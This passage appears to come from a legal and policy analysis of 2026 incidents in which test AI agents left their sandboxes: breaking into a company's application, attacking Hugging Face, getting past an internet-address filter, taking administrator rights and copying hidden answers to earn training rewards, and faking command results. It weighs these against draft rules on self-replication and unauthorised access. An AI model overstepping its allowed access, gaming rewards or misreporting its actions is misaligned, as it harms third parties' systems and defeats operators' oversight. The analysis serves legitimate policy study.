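An internal test model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own.

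Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July and four days later notified the organisations, except one it had not yet reached. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases, and considers them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That view seems fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that its target was real.

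Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the chance that a Claude model with internet access will attack a stranger. The rate could be far higher among runs that had both an open internet connection and a task that pointed outside the test, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of those there were.

### Other incidents in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 122 test runs. OpenAI has said incidents involving the Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

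On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. An agent that does only this has broken its operator's limits, but it hasn't spread, because sending a question doesn't start anything on the other machine or leave anything there for the agent to return to.

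### What the agents did and did not do

The table covers the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail. "None described" means that the company's own account contains no example.

| Incident | Unauthorised access | Unauthorised presence | Spawning | Propagation | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents set up relays on Hugging Face, May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described |
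| OpenAI's agents in OpenAI's own systems, June and July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Opus 4.7 enters a company's systems | Yes | Arguably, as it took credentials | None described | None described | No |
| Mythos 5 publishes a package | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's test model enters an application | Yes | None described | None described | None described | No |

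Every "yes" under spawning depends on counting ordinary processes, such as the relays, the control script and the package. If spawning meant only starting another AI agent, these entries would change to "none described", and so would those under propagation. The package wasn't a worm, because the 15 systems it reached had downloaded it and it made no further copies.

The evidence that the agents didn't copy themselves is good but incomplete, and it comes largely from the companies whose agents were involved. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and about 7% of the records they reviewed contained command results that agents had faked, though the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. The agents also had little reason to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already supplied thousands of them and they needed information about a scorer more than extra agents. The lack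 of copying therefore doesn't show that they couldn't have done it, or that an agent facing shutdown wouldn't.

### Which rules would have applied

A ban on self-replication alone would not have covered any of these incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, which legislators could consider the most serious case so far of agents acting outside their limits.

A rule against entering a computer or leaving something on it without the owner's permission fits the facts much better. Whether anyone would have broken it depends on what the rule requires the operator to have known. The table includes paragraph (a) of the illustrative redraft above, which covers knowingly or recklessly running an agent that leaves a means of access on someone else's system.

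| Rule | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Anthropic's package | Anthropic's other two incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-replication | Not broken | Not broken | Not broken |
| Ban on unauthorised access, whatever the operator knew | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Redraft, paragraph (a) | Arguable | Probably not broken | Probably not broken |
| Clause on systems designed to spread without permission, judged by purpose | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

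The control script and the connection to the private network were both means of access, so OpenAI's agents did what paragraph (a) forbids. A prosecutor would then point to the warnings OpenAI had. In May, its agents had used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face itself, and an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory, and two days later the company restarted the same kind of test.

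OpenAI could answer that it had repaired the flaws it knew of, and that the agents then used new ones. It also says its incident-response leaders didn't realise how significant the message board was. Recklessness requires someone to have recognised the risk, and knowledge scattered among several teams may not meet that requirement. The result would probably depend on messages between the staff who approved the restart.

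Anthropic and Irregular didn't know about the open connection, so recklessness would be hard to prove against either. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal it. A duty to make these checks would therefore have covered Anthropic's incidents better than an offence, and the company could have complied without predicting what its models would do.

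### Whether training or testing can amount to design

A clause about systems designed to spread seems not to cover these incidents, because neither company wanted its agents to leave the test. The best counter-argument is that OpenAI chose nearly everything that led to the attack. It trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. It then gave thousands of copies a hacking test with safeguards removed, and let some run for days on tasks that may have had no solution.

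OpenAI also unintentionally rewarded the model for going around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied the answer and received the reward. In another, it had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took administrator rights over its machine and used them to change the time. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the model's training runs.

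This resembles the invented company whose agent learned to leave spare copies on other departments' machines. A legislature could cover both cases by defining "design" to include any behaviour that training rewards. But OpenAI meant to reward finished tasks, and its instructions for ExploitGym ruled out the methods the agents used. The training records show how the tendency arose, but not that anyone wanted it, which a test of purpose such as the German one would require. They would still be strong evidence that the company had been careless.

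The argument from test design applies more naturally to Anthropic, since a hacking exercise instructs a model to attack another system. Anthropic designed its tests to make a model break into computers, but the intended targets belonged to the exercise, so the tests were not designed to make it break in without permission. A clause that omitted the words "without permission" would cover these tests and every properly isolated hacking test.

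The counter-argument becomes stronger after an incident. OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In early results, the instructions and software that customers' models use could reduce the rate by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's test is close to the test of tendency suggested earlier, and it shows that a company can run one.

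OpenAI restricted access to the research model. If a company instead ran such a model again under the same conditions, with a high measured rate and a route to the internet, it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee the next break-in. The knowledge-based offence suggested earlier would then cover the company, even if it had not designed the agents to spread.
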